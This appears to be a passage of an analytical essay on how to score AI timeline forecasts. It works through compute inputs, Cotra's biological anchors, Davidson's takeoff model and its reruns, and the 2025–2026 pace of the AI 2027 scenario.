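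Even the figure of 20 is unreliable, because the models with the most training compute often aren't the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, o3 is 0.91 units above GPT-4, or more than 1.9 units per OOM of training compute. The average across the three Llama families, with algorithms held fixed, is about 0.39 units per OOM. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, capability rose while training compute fell, which gives a meaningless negative ratio. As in Hansen's Scenario C, the ratio is of little use for scoring when the input hardly changes.

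*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes most of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Epoch AI writes that until late 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in later stages. At that ratio, increasing the later stages tenfold would raise total training compute by only 9%, or 0.04 orders of magnitude. Yet the new techniques allowed developers to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Someone tracking total training compute would see a large gain in capability with almost no change in the input.

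This distortion should fade as the later stages take up more of the total. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that if those stages kept growing at the same pace, they would dominate the cost of training in little more than a year. But reasoning models also use more compute when they answer questions, which training compute doesn't include. A scorer can compare models at the same cost per task, or treat compute at answer time as a separate input.

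Total research compute is another possible input, since it includes experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. Any choice of input leaves some ambiguity. For example, if a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

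Scoring a forecast in percentage points can create a false model error when a benchmark is near its ceiling. Suppose a benchmark follows the ECI curve with a slope of 0.2, an AI model scores 50% on it, and each OOM of compute adds 10 ECI points. The expected score rises to 88% after one OOM, 98% after two, and 99.8% after three. The gain per OOM stays at 10 ECI points but falls from 38 percentage points to 10 and then to less than 2. A forecaster who expected 10 ECI points per OOM was right, but a scorer using percentages might conclude that the effect of compute had collapsed. Converting the scores to ECI helps until they are very close to 100%, where small differences are mostly noise. For its indices of particular skills, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks.

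A simple check is to calculate the response separately for each half of the period. In the example, the forecaster's response was wrong by 3 points per OOM. If the real response changed by at least that much between the halves, the scorer has no steady value to compare with the forecast and should report only the total error.

### Whether input errors count

Climate scientists have a good reason for setting input errors aside. Hausfather and colleagues argue that nobody can expect climate modellers to predict emissions accurately, because emissions depend on human behaviour, technology and economic growth. Modellers often publish several emissions paths so that readers can see what would happen under each. EIA's *AEO Retrospective 2025* (2026) similarly describes the agency's energy projections as "not statements of what will happen" but of what could happen under given assumptions, including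 paths for GDP and oil prices that come from outside.

Some AI forecasters can use the same defence. Whitfill and colleagues built a web app that converts any future path for compute into the matching path for time horizons, so they aren't to blame if someone enters a path that turns out to be wrong. But many forecasters choose the inputs themselves and publish a single date, which is what most readers want. In the worked example, a government preparing for a 20-point gain in four years would have had less than three. Learning that the forecaster had been wrong about compute rather than about AI would not have helped it. O'Neill and Desai call the total error the "visible error" because it is the error that users of a projection see.

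AI forecasters have less reason than climate modellers to treat inputs as outside their field. Warming has little effect on emissions over the next few years, but AI progress quickly affects how much companies invest in compute and how fast they find better algorithms. Predicting those effects is part of predicting AI, so excusing every input error would excuse some mistakes about AI itself.

Counting input errors in full can also misjudge a forecaster's model. A war or a new export control could ruin the forecast of someone who understood the technology well, while a lucky guess about spending might rescue a forecast from a poor model. In the climate study, Mitchell's 1970 projection got the temperature nearly right because its errors cancelled. Hausfather and colleagues found that about 9 of the 17 projections had forcing within the range of the observational estimates. For those, the plain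 comparison was already a reasonable test of the model, so the treatment of input errors mattered mainly for the other eight.

Reporting both scores serves readers with different purposes, but it doesn't settle who forecast better. A second forecaster might have correctly expected 4 OOMs but thought each would add only 5 points. That forecast would also be 20 points, which is 8 too low, so the two forecasters would tie on the total. Given the right inputs, however, the second model misses by 8 points and the first by 12, so someone with a reliable estimate of future compute should prefer the second. Someone who also has to rely on the forecaster for the inputs should consider that the first was wrong about compute by a factor of 100.

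The fairest rule is to hold forecasters to what they claimed. If they offered the inputs as assumptions for readers to change, the score on the response should come first. If they published a date or a level of capability as their own prediction, the total error should come first, even if the model was good. They have to make that choice before the outcome is known, because afterwards anyone with a wrong date could say it had always been conditional.

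## Compute-based timeline models, scored

Cotra's 2020 report and Davidson's 2023 model each use assumptions about compute to estimate when AI that would transform the economy will arrive. Others have since replaced the assumed inputs with measured ones, which makes the estimated dates many years earlier. People still dispute how much of that change comes from the inputs and how much from a different view of what such an AI requires.

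### From biological anchors to a date

Cotra forecast when AI would become *transformative*, meaning that its impact would be at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. According to Epoch AI's guide to her report, she asked how much compute it would take to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer could afford that much.

For the first question, she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six estimates of the compute needed to match it. She called these biological anchors.

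| Anchor | What the estimate is based on | Median FLOP | Weight | Requirement halves every | Most that algorithms can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 3 years | 2 OOMs |
| Genome | Brain-speed network with one parameter per byte of the genome | 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 3 OOMs |
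| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 3 OOMs |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2 years | 4 OOMs |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 5 OOMs |

The horizon is the amount of experience a network needs before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. Training takes more compute when the horizon is longer, because each change takes more experience to evaluate. Cotra's weights on the anchors add up to 90%, and she kept the other 10% for the possibility that all of them are too low.

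The second question depends on three trends. Cotra assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, and that this spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would reduce the compute required at the rates in the table, up to a maximum reduction for each anchor.

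The medium-horizon anchor, for example, requires 3×10³⁴ FLOP. By Cotra's assumptions, a dollar would buy about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so a billion dollars would buy 4×10²⁶, which is 7.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs) too few. Each year, higher spending adds 0.15 OOMs, cheaper chips add 0.12 and better algorithms add 0.15. At that combined rate of 0.42 OOMs a year, the gap closes in 18.7 years, in 2043. This simplified calculation counts algorithmic progress only from 2025 and leaves out the limit on spending, which begins to matter in the early 2040s.

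With all the anchors combined, Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median, 2052, to 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's framework but allowed AI to speed up its own development. His basic formula is:

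effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, AI would need 10³⁶ FLOP to do all cognitive tasks and 10³² to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. At each step, his simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can do. It then adds AI's work to human research on chips and software and calculates how much better and cheaper both become. In the simulation, each time cumulative spending on hardware research doubles, FLOP per dollar doubles about five times. The equivalent figure for software is 1.25 doublings.

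Davidson also assumed that investment would speed up once AI could readily automate about 6% of economic tasks, which he called "wake up". In his best-guess scenario, crossing the 4 orders of magnitude from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about 12 years if AI does none of the research and about five if it helps.

In 10,000 runs of Davidson's model with varied assumptions, the median date for full automation was 2043. With the same distribution of compute requirements, the corresponding date from Cotra's model was 2053. The interactive version of Davidson's model gives about 2040 at its original settings, and most reruns start from those settings.

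### Scoring the inputs

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He used John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, with measurements mostly from Epoch AI. Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had come close on the growth of spending and the fall in the price of compute, but had ignored the lengthening of training runs, which let developers get more compute from the same chips. Their big mistake was to assume algorithmic progress of about 30% a year. The measured rate was about 200%, so efficiency tripled every year. Overall, he writes, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

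The figure of 3.6 is doubtful. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical compute, which he multiplies by 3.0 for algorithms to get 10.7. Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 multiply to between 2.3 and 2.6, depending on the anchor, and Crox gives 2.5 for Davidson's original settings. Davidson's report also has a higher rate, since he expected effective compute to grow about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) after "wake up" before slowing to 2.5-fold (0.4 orders of magnitude).

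The choice of baseline has a large effect on the date. Alexander describes the distance Cotra's model has to cover as about 12 OOMs, roughly the gap between GPT-3 in 2020 and the middle of her requirements. At a constant rate, the time to cross it would be:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Origin of the figure | Years to cross 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Davidson's original settings; close to Cotra's rates after 2025 | 30.2 |
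| 3.6× | Alexander's figure for both models | 21.6 |
| 5× | Davidson's rate just after "wake up" | 17.1 |
| 10.7× | Alexander's measured figure | 11.7 |

Only the first rate gives a date near Cotra's median when counted from 2020. The baseline also affects the verdict on spending and prices. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about 77% of the shortfall in growth if the forecasters expected growth by a factor of 3.6 a year, but only 57% if they expected 2.5. In the second case, they underestimated the growth of physical compute by a factor of almost two a year, so it is hard to call their forecast of spending and prices close.

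Even this comparison is slightly unfair to Cotra, because her yearly rates start in 2025, while most of the measurements cover earlier years. She expected physical compute to increase rapidly between 2020 and 2025 and more slowly afterwards, so the fairest test of that forecast is the level she predicted for 2025. Five years ahead, she predicted 4×10²⁶ FLOP, only 20% below the roughly 5×10²⁶ used for Grok 4, the largest run from 2025 known to Epoch AI.

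She was partly lucky, because her original forecast seems to have overestimated both the price of compute and the training budget, and these errors offset each other. By 2022 she had raised her estimate of what a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8×10¹⁸ FLOP, and had become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by then. At the new price, 5×10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $130 million. Mitchell's 1970 climate projection had similar offsetting errors, combining weak forcing with a strong response. Alexander's comparison of growth rates can't reveal this, because an error in the starting level doesn't affect a growth rate.

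Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, produced a rival forecast by putting superforecasters' answers from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into Cotra's model. The median superforecaster expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Their longer-run answers implied that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years. Together, these rates make physical compute grow 1.3-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold in Cotra's model after 2025. With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date for transformative AI moves to about 2090.

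By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates had passed the superforecasters' 2024 figures for both the cost of the largest run and the FLOP a dollar could buy. Cotra's updated 2022 figure for FLOP per dollar was also too low, but closer. Her $1 billion figure for the largest run was far above the estimated cost of any run so far, so Hadshar could not yet say whose forecast of that cost was better. The superforecasters were closer on algorithmic progress. Their answers implied that the compute requirement would halve every 1.6 years, but their question was about a single image-recognition test, so the two forecasts aren't of the same quantity.

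### The error in algorithmic progress

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, or by half about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress on transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at a vague goal, so she chose halving times of 2 to 3.5 years.

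A natural baseline is the study's own trend, which works out at 68% a year. Measured against a true rate of 200%, Cotra's 30% has a skill of about −0.44 on a logarithmic scale. Her forecast would have been more accurate if she had used the trend, the only recent number she had, without adjusting it. The trend was also too low. In the 12-OOM example, using it instead of her 30% shortens the wait from 21.6 years to 18.0, still far above 11.7.

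Alexander attributes the rest of the error to the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019. Estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier are uncertain, but even the low end of Epoch AI's earlier range, 1.8-fold a year, is well above what Cotra assumed.

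Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She put most of her effort into estimating the compute requirement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that this distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, so it was a reasonable place to look for the biggest uncertainty. But a small error in the yearly rate of algorithmic progress compounds over decades.

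Two critics noticed the weakness before the results were known. A blogger called Nostalgebraist argued that the report's complexity hid its dependence on one or two rough guesses, but focused on Moore's law and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, said that algorithms would probably improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also objected that she had used single values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and the price of compute. With ranges, her model would have given more weight to early dates.

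### Whether one correction is enough

Alexander defends the method by arguing that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. This is true in the 12-OOM example. If effective compute was expected to grow 3.6-fold a year, including 1.3-fold from algorithms, replacing 1.3 with 3.0 shortens the wait from 21.6 years to 13.1. Correcting physical compute as well shortens it by only another year and a half.

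Cotra's actual model includes a limit, left out of the example, on how much better algorithms could ever reduce each anchor's compute requirement. In the medium-horizon calculation that limit is 3 OOMs, and the original forecast already used 2.8 of them. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they reach the limit in about six years. Cheaper chips and higher spending still have to cover the other 4.9 OOMs at the old rate, which takes 18.0 years in all. The original forecast was 18.7 years, so correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by less than a year.

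If the limit on total algorithmic progress is also removed, the same correction moves the date from 2043 to 2035. Correcting physical compute as well moves it to 2032. So Alexander is right that correcting for faster algorithmic progress fixes most of the forecast, but only if the limit is removed too. That limit was also doubtful by 2025. Five years of threefold annual progress amount to 2.4 OOMs, more than the 2 OOMs that Cotra allowed in total for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. At 1.8-fold a year, progress would have reached only 1.3 OOMs, so the evidence against those limits depends on which estimate is right.

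### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Crox made two separate changes to Davidson's model. First he replaced the inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, in which physical compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so that effective compute grows about 12-fold. Then he lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2×10³². He reported the date after each change, which makes it possible to separate them:

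| | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 2×10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's inputs | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's inputs | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

The split between the two changes depends on which is applied first. Taking "2040" and "2032" as the middle of those years, the new inputs move the forecast 5.7 years earlier if applied first and 3.7 if applied second. The lower requirement moves it 8 years earlier if applied first and 6 if applied second. Averaged over both orders, the inputs account for 4.7 years of the shift and the requirement for 7.0, or about 60%. Crox credits the inputs with about half, which matches the figures when the inputs are applied first.

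With Epoch AI's numbers as the only new inputs, Davidson's model gives late 2034. Alexander writes that Crox got 2030 this way, and he treats that as evidence that the old model needed only better inputs. But the 2030 date is an average of three scenarios that Crox built with his new requirements and some further assumptions about future slowdowns. His central scenario gives 2027 or 2028, his aggressive one 2026 and his conservative one 2035. All three start from a judgement about how much AI could already do.

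Crox estimated that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and corresponded to roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% automation would take 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5% on that scale, Crox calculated that full automation would require 2×10³² FLOP. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence and considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. His conservative scenario starts at 1% and assumes a distance of 8 orders of magnitude, which raises the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP.

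The requirement is part of the model because it specifies what a given amount of effective compute can achieve. Nobody has measured it, because nobody has trained an AI that can automate the whole economy. Crox's 4.7 years is an estimate of how much Davidson's inputs delayed his date, while the 7.0 years applies only if his requirement was wrong by as much as Crox thinks. In climate terms, the first correction uses observed forcing and the second uses a new guess at climate sensitivity.

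Davidson had already shown how much the requirement mattered. In 2023 he reran his simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, which moved the median date from 2043 to 2034 without any change to the inputs. He also estimated that assuming faster software progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years. This was a good estimate of his model's sensitivity, since all of Crox's new inputs together moved the date by five or six years.

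### The argument over the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had argued that no one could know in advance how much compute AGI would require. In his 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he says that the arrival of AGI depends on the available compute, the progress of knowledge about AI, and the compute needed at any given level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the available compute from graphs, but he says they know almost nothing about the compute needed at a given level of knowledge, and that ignorance of any one of the three factors is enough to ruin the forecast.

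His main example is Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010. Moravec expected human-level AI at around that time because he had estimated the brain's computing power at the same figure. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, without human-level AI. His hardware forecast was almost exactly right, and nearly all of his error came from his estimate of the computing power that human-level AI would require, so he would have scored very well in 2008 if only his inputs had been checked.

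Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of Cotra's report. According to Karnofsky, Cotra argued that once developers could afford to build transformative AI by simply scaling up the methods of 2020, somebody would probably have built it, either that way or by a cheaper route. She did not assume that they would scale up those methods, so her date would be something like an upper limit.

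Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's framework with climate models in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. As he understands it, a climate model combines every major factor that could affect the temperature and produces a best estimate. Cotra's framework leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of obtaining training data, so he used it to set rough limits on reasonable opinion. For example, he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more and had little sympathy for estimates above 50%.

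This reading is too generous to Cotra, because transformative AI (TAI) could arrive 20 years early without counting against her report. She expected her method to overestimate the time needed in some respects, but thought other factors pushed the opposite way. On balance, she wrote, the most reasonable interpretation was "a rough central estimate for when TAI will be developed". A scorer should therefore count an early arrival as an error, though a single surprise would not refute a forecast that gave TAI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030.

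A critical reply to Alexander's retrospective revives Yudkowsky's case. It argues that Cotra's conclusion was wrong, that her method was unsound, and that progress since 2024 has come from a change she did not model.

The first point depends mostly on what counts as success. The reply says that Yudkowsky's date was much better than Cotra's, but Yudkowsky gave few numbers to compare. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions one not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030. Yudkowsky seems to have been right that the date would be earlier than Cotra's median, though not for the main reason he gave. He expected researchers to find a new approach before the old one succeeded, whereas Alexander argues that the old one succeeded sooner than Cotra had thought.

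Criticism of the method centres on the evolution anchor, for which Cotra estimated the computing done by every nervous system in history by treating the average animal as a nematode, a tiny worm. Yudkowsky argues that if the same process produced such a strange anchor, averaging it with others can't make the result trustworthy. Alexander responds that the extreme anchors cancel and that the plausible middle one gives nearly the same answer by itself. The weights partly support Alexander. The anchors below the medium-horizon one have a combined weight of 30%, and adding it brings the total to 60%, so the median requirement falls around that anchor. Raising the evolution anchor above its estimate of 10⁴¹ would hardly change the median. But that doesn't show that a brain-based estimate is right, which is what Yudkowsky disputed.

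On the third point, the reply notes that each GPT generation before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the last, but that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to reasoning models. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judges that GPT-5 was probably not based on a much better pretrained model, which it takes as some evidence that OpenAI sees weak returns from more pretraining. Alexander accepts that the pace of progress changed in 2024 but thinks the change is too small to matter on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude.

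If reasoning techniques are worth a one-off tenfold gain in pretraining compute, they remove one of the 12 orders of magnitude, which saves only about a year at the measured growth rate. If they permanently raise the yearly rate of progress, they matter much more, because the gain repeats every year. Effective-compute accounting can count either change as algorithmic progress. This keeps Cotra's framework intact, but it also makes it hard to recognise the change of method Yudkowsky predicted, even if it happens.

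Others suspect that the inputs hardly mattered because forecasters adjusted them to reach a date they already wanted. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, social pressure would have led her to change some other number to reach a respectable date. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 update shortened her timeline through about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so she had little freedom in choosing that estimate, and that most of her other inputs turned out about right.

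Neither side can settle this from the published model. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, recalls adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet to his own views at the time and getting a median of around 2030. His result shows that the 2050 date depended heavily on who chose the settings, though it proves nothing about Cotra's motives. A scorer therefore learns more from checking each input than from checking the date.

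### What can be scored already

Scorers can already judge the two models' projections of spending, prices, physical compute and algorithmic progress up to the present, as far as the records allow. They can also check some of Cotra's ceilings. They can't yet calculate a final model error for either forecast, because that depends on how much compute transformative AI turns out to need.

They can, however, test the anchors one at a time. If effective compute passes an anchor and transformative AI does not follow within a few years, that anchor was probably too low. In mid-2025 the largest known training run had used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for five years, this equals roughly 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, or 12 times the lifetime anchor's median. The next table extends the calculation, assuming that physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year. The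 ranges come from algorithmic progress of 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year.

| Anchor | Year effective compute reaches its median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Already passed | By 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2028 | 2026–2030 |
| Genome | 2029 | 2027–2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2030 | 2028–2033 |
| Long horizon | 2033 | 2030–2036 |
| Evolution | 2037 | 2033–2041 |

These dates are for tests, not for transformative AI. They will be later if the growth of training runs has slowed, which is possible because no known run in the year after Grok 4 was larger. Passing a median doesn't rule out an anchor, because Cotra gave each one a wide distribution. She also expected other obstacles, such as data and safety testing, to cause delays in the short run.

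The short-horizon anchor can't be ruled out until compute gets closer to 10³² FLOP. Alexander tries to rule it out already by noting that AI can do most tasks that take people a few seconds, as METR's measurements show, yet AGI has not arrived. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a network needs to learn from one piece of feedback. A model could learn from feedback on very short stretches of experience and still complete a long task.

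The AI Futures Project has since replaced the biological part altogether. Its model forecasts when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, and it uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute required. The requirement is still an extrapolation, because someone has to decide how long a time horizon such an AI needs. But researchers can measure time horizons every few months, so a scorer can check long before the predicted date whether compute is having the expected effect.

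## Dated scenarios, scored

*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* each describe the next few years as a story with dates and figures. Scorers can check these stories every few months instead of waiting for transformative AI, as they must with Cotra's and Davidson's models. But the figures are in different units, from dollars to benchmark points, and much of each story has no figures.

### The pace multiplier

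Lifland and Kokotajlo put unlike figures on one scale by giving each a *pace multiplier*, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is keeping up with *AI 2027*, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. A scorer can calculate the multiplier from levels or from dates:

pace by level = progress made by a given date / progress in the scenario by that date

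pace by date = time the scenario takes to reach a level / time it really took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. The scenario put the company's valuation at $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure by October, after six months, so its valuation grew about a third as fast as in the scenario.

The two ways of measuring pace agree if the scenario's progress is steady, but can differ a lot if it speeds up. Suppose a scenario predicts 1 unit of progress in its first year and 3 more in its second, but actual progress after two years is only 1 unit. The pace is 1/4 by level, because 1 of the 4 predicted units has been made. It is 1/2 by date, because the first unit took two years instead of one. Progress in *AI 2027* speeds up throughout, so a scorer should say which measure they used.

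A pace by level, p, also determines the skill score against a baseline of no change. If p is below 1, the scenario's progress is 1/p times the real progress, so its error is (1/p − 1) times the real progress, and:

skill = 2 − 1/p

A pace of 0.75 gives a skill of 0.67, and a pace of 0.65 gives 0.46. At 0.5 the skill is zero, so a scenario that runs twice as fast as reality does no better than a forecast of no change.

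### AI 2027's predictions for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo chose a headline pace of about 65%, which is an average over categories. Different ways of averaging gave 58 to 66%. The individual predictions have a higher mean (75%) and median (84%) because nearly half of them concern compute, which was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo give compute less weight because most of their uncertainty is about how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

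Uncertainty about how capability responds to compute is a reason to score inputs and outcomes separately instead of averaging them. A scenario averages 75% if compute grows at the predicted pace and capability at half its predicted pace, and also if both grow at 75% of the predicted pace. But in the first case the scenario's model is faulty, while in the second it only assumed too much compute.

| | Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
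|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Compute growth in general | Rapid | Mostly on pace |
| Input | Largest training run, late 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 5×10²⁶ in the largest known run |
| Outcome | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Outcome | Time horizon at 80% success | Published curve | 0.66 of the pace |
| Outcome | Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
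| Outcome | Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Outcome | How much AI speeds up AI software research | Rising from early 2025 | Behind pace |

At face value, compute grew as forecast and capability lagged, so the scenario's estimate of how much capability would increase with compute was too high. That conclusion is weaker if capability depends mainly on the size of the largest training run, which also fell short of the forecast. Revenue depends both on how much capability the compute produces and on how much customers pay for that capability. If capability was behind and revenue slightly ahead, customers paid more for a given capability than in the scenario, and the two errors roughly cancelled in the revenue forecast.

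The benchmark results also depend on which scores are counted. On SWE-bench Verified, Lifland and Kokotajlo start from 72%, so the scenario's gain is 13 points and the actual gain was 2.5, which gives a pace by level of 0.19 and a skill of −3.2. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) instead used scores that Anthropic got by running a model several times on each problem and selecting the best answer. By that count, the top score in August was 80% and a comparable score from before the scenario was 70.3%, so the pace is 9.7/14.7, or 0.66.

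The measured pace on OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, varies as much. In the scenario, the top score rises from 38% to 65% by August 2025, or 5.4 points a month. By late September, the best model scored about 62% on a repaired version of the test, which is 0.74 times the scenario's pace. A commenter estimated that the best score on the original version was 55.6%, a pace of 0.54. Days later, a system that ran GPT-5 ten times per task reached 70%, a pace of 0.99.

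*Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that reality was behind by "weeks, not months". Commenters replied that a one-month delay is large for a five-month forecast. They added that nobody seemed to have published a slower forecast of the same benchmarks for comparison. One thought even a committed sceptic would not have predicted a much larger error for 2025.

The forecast of the research speed-up scored badly partly because its starting figure was wrong. *AI 2027* set that figure too high because METR had not yet published its trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. By the end of 2025, AI Futures Project's estimate had only reached the level originally assumed for the start of the year. That meant almost no progress from the original starting figure, but plenty from the corrected one. The team told readers that this arguably made the grade unfairly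 harsh. The starting figure was still an error in the forecast, but it was an error about the present, so a scorer should list it separately from the growth rate.

### What pace to expect

The scenario ran faster than its authors' median forecasts, so they expected a pace below 1. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best company engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Kokotajlo's median for this event was then 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. If we take the middle of each year and stretch the whole scenario evenly, those medians imply that reality would run at about 0.6 and 0.4 of the scenario's speed. Events in 2025 moved at 0.65 of that speed, slightly faster than Kokotajlo's median implied and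 much faster than Lifland's.

Dated scenarios may also predict events too early because of how people write them. If a writer repeatedly picks the most likely next step, the total timeline tends to be too short, because each step can take much longer than expected but only a little less time. Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* raised this, and one of the scenario's writers replied that the team had only partly worked that way.

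In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90%. Some of the rise may come from a change in the list of predictions. The update dropped the mid-2025 benchmarks, including the very low result for SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about compute, which had mostly been on pace. These removals push the average in opposite directions, so a reader can't tell how much of the change reflects new progress. A scorer who updates a grade should also publish the result for the original list.

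Their largest miss was on how prominent AI would become among the public. They had chosen a survey to measure this, and it showed no progress, though AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. Perhaps they should have, but forecasters could escape almost any failure if they were allowed to replace a measure after it produced a miss. The original measure has to stay in the score, with the new one beside it.

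### The mistaken graph

A physicist who blogs as titotal complained that the curve on the time horizon graph accompanying *AI 2027* did not come from the team's model. The team agreed that they should have made this clear. Lifland had drawn a simplified curve and run out of time to replace it. The team later found that the curve also contained a bug.

The team had meant each doubling of the horizon to take 15% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.9, and the total approaches 4/0.15, or about 27 months. After that the horizon is infinite, by which the team means that AI can do any task people can, however long it takes them. The code instead applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. Doubling a logarithm squares the number, so a horizon of 16 minutes would go to 256 minutes instead of 32. The published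 curve therefore climbed much too steeply in 2025, though it was close to the intended one by early 2027.

Real horizons in 2025 fell well short of the published curve, which is the one to grade, but grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model. The team chose that run from those in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so the result shows that 2025 resembled a fast run, not that the model's median was right.

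One year is also too short to distinguish a steepening curve from a steady one. If horizons start at 12 minutes in March 2025, they double 2.5 times by the end of the year on a curve with the intended 15% rule and a first doubling of about four months, compared with 2.25 times on a steady trend of one doubling every four months. No available measurement could detect so small a difference, though the two curves imply very different horizons in later years.

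A hindcast exposed another bug sooner. When titotal ran the model backwards, it produced speed-ups below 1, which would mean that early AI had slowed research down. The model assumed that AI speeds up research by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those two factors, 3.06. Lifland had intended to average only the gains above 1 (0.1 and 7.5), which gives a factor of 1.87. Fixing this bug alone made the median date nine months later. With all the fixes that titotal and another critic prompted, the median in one version moved from August 2027 to November 2029. Hindcasts can reveal mistakes like this before any forecast comes due, although a good result is only weak evidence for a model.

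### The figures for 2026

In *AI 2027*, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. Todd counted $100 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic combined by July, so the larger of the two had at least $50 billion with five months left in the year. Revenue is on pace with the scenario or ahead of it.

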